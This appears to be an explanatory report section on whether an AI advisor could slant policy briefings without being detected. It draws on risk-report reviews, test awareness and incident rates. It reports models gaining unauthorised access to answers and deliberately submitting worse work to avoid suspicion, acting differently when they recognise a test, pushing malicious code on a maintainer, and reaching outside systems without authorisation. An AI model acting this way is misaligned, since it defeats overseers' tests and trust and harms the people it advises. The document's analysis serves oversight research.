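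An advisor that slants its advice only on data centres would belong to this less certain category. The harm would also be far short of a catastrophe, so a ministry could not infer from even a well-founded rating of "low" how often it will receive slanted briefings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) states that the company rated misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low" in its previous report.

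Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR, an independent evaluator. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their reassurance therefore weakens as models become more capable.

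The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

METR had more access in an earlier pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). That exercise was about rogue deployments, in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control, so it has little bearing on whether a model gives honest advice.

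If a developer's own tests showed that a new model deceived people or went beyond its authorised tasks, the developer would have good reason to hold it back. But deceiving people about a task is different from steering them towards an outcome, and a model can do the first without any lasting aim.

Some models hide what they have done without being told to. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, the company's account of how it tested the model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An advisor would need the same skill to escape scrutiny, which it might do by including a few criticisms of the data centre. Mythos, though, was apparently just trying to do well on the task.

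Developers' safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs extra safeguards, address a different risk from unprompted slanting. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk in its own framework that April. Developers also test whether a model can lead people to bad decisions without those people noticing. A model could reach any of these thresholds without ever slanting its advice unprompted. A mild bias could also affect thousands of decisions even if the model stayed below every threshold.

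### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, as models did in selected transcripts from Højmark and colleagues. In one, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's preferences and the user's as a test, and submitted the code the user would prefer. Even behaviour that looks loyal to the user can be an attempt to score well. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), one model tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, and newer models behaved better. AISI and Anthropic reportedly disagree about whether training or awareness of being tested explains the difference.

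A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model slants 5% of its real answers, and a developer tests it on 200 questions. If the model cannot tell tests from real use, the chance that all 200 answers are clean is

0.95^200 = 0.00004, or about 0.004%.

Now suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and answers those honestly. It then slants only 0.5% of its test answers, and the chance of a clean result is

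0.995^200 = 0.37, or 37%.

A clean result would almost rule out the first model but would be only weak evidence about the second. More questions would help unless the slant is confined to a subject the test leaves out. Reading the model's written reasoning is only a partial remedy. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

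Training against bad behaviour can also make tests less informative. If a model learns that tests penalise deception, it may stop deceiving people altogether or stop only where it expects somebody to check, and in either case it would pass the same test the next time.

### Incidents without a denominator

Incidents in real use avoid the problem of test awareness, but they seldom show how common a behaviour is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is unusual in giving the number of records searched. In the incidents it assesses, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' computer systems during security evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

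Anthropic first found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which puts the rate at about one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because the wider search included a huge number of transcripts in which the model had no opportunity to do anything similar. For slanted advice, the right denominator would be the number of decisions in which the advisor had something to gain, which nobody can count without knowing its goals.

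The search also depended on visible traces. An automatic scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed the 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic's original search had still missed a set of relevant transcripts. A slanted briefing contains nothing as easy to search for as a web address. If the ministry reviewed its decision, it would find a well-written briefing, a vote for the data centre and minutes repeating the briefing's reasons, while the grid operator's letter would still be on page 340 of the application.
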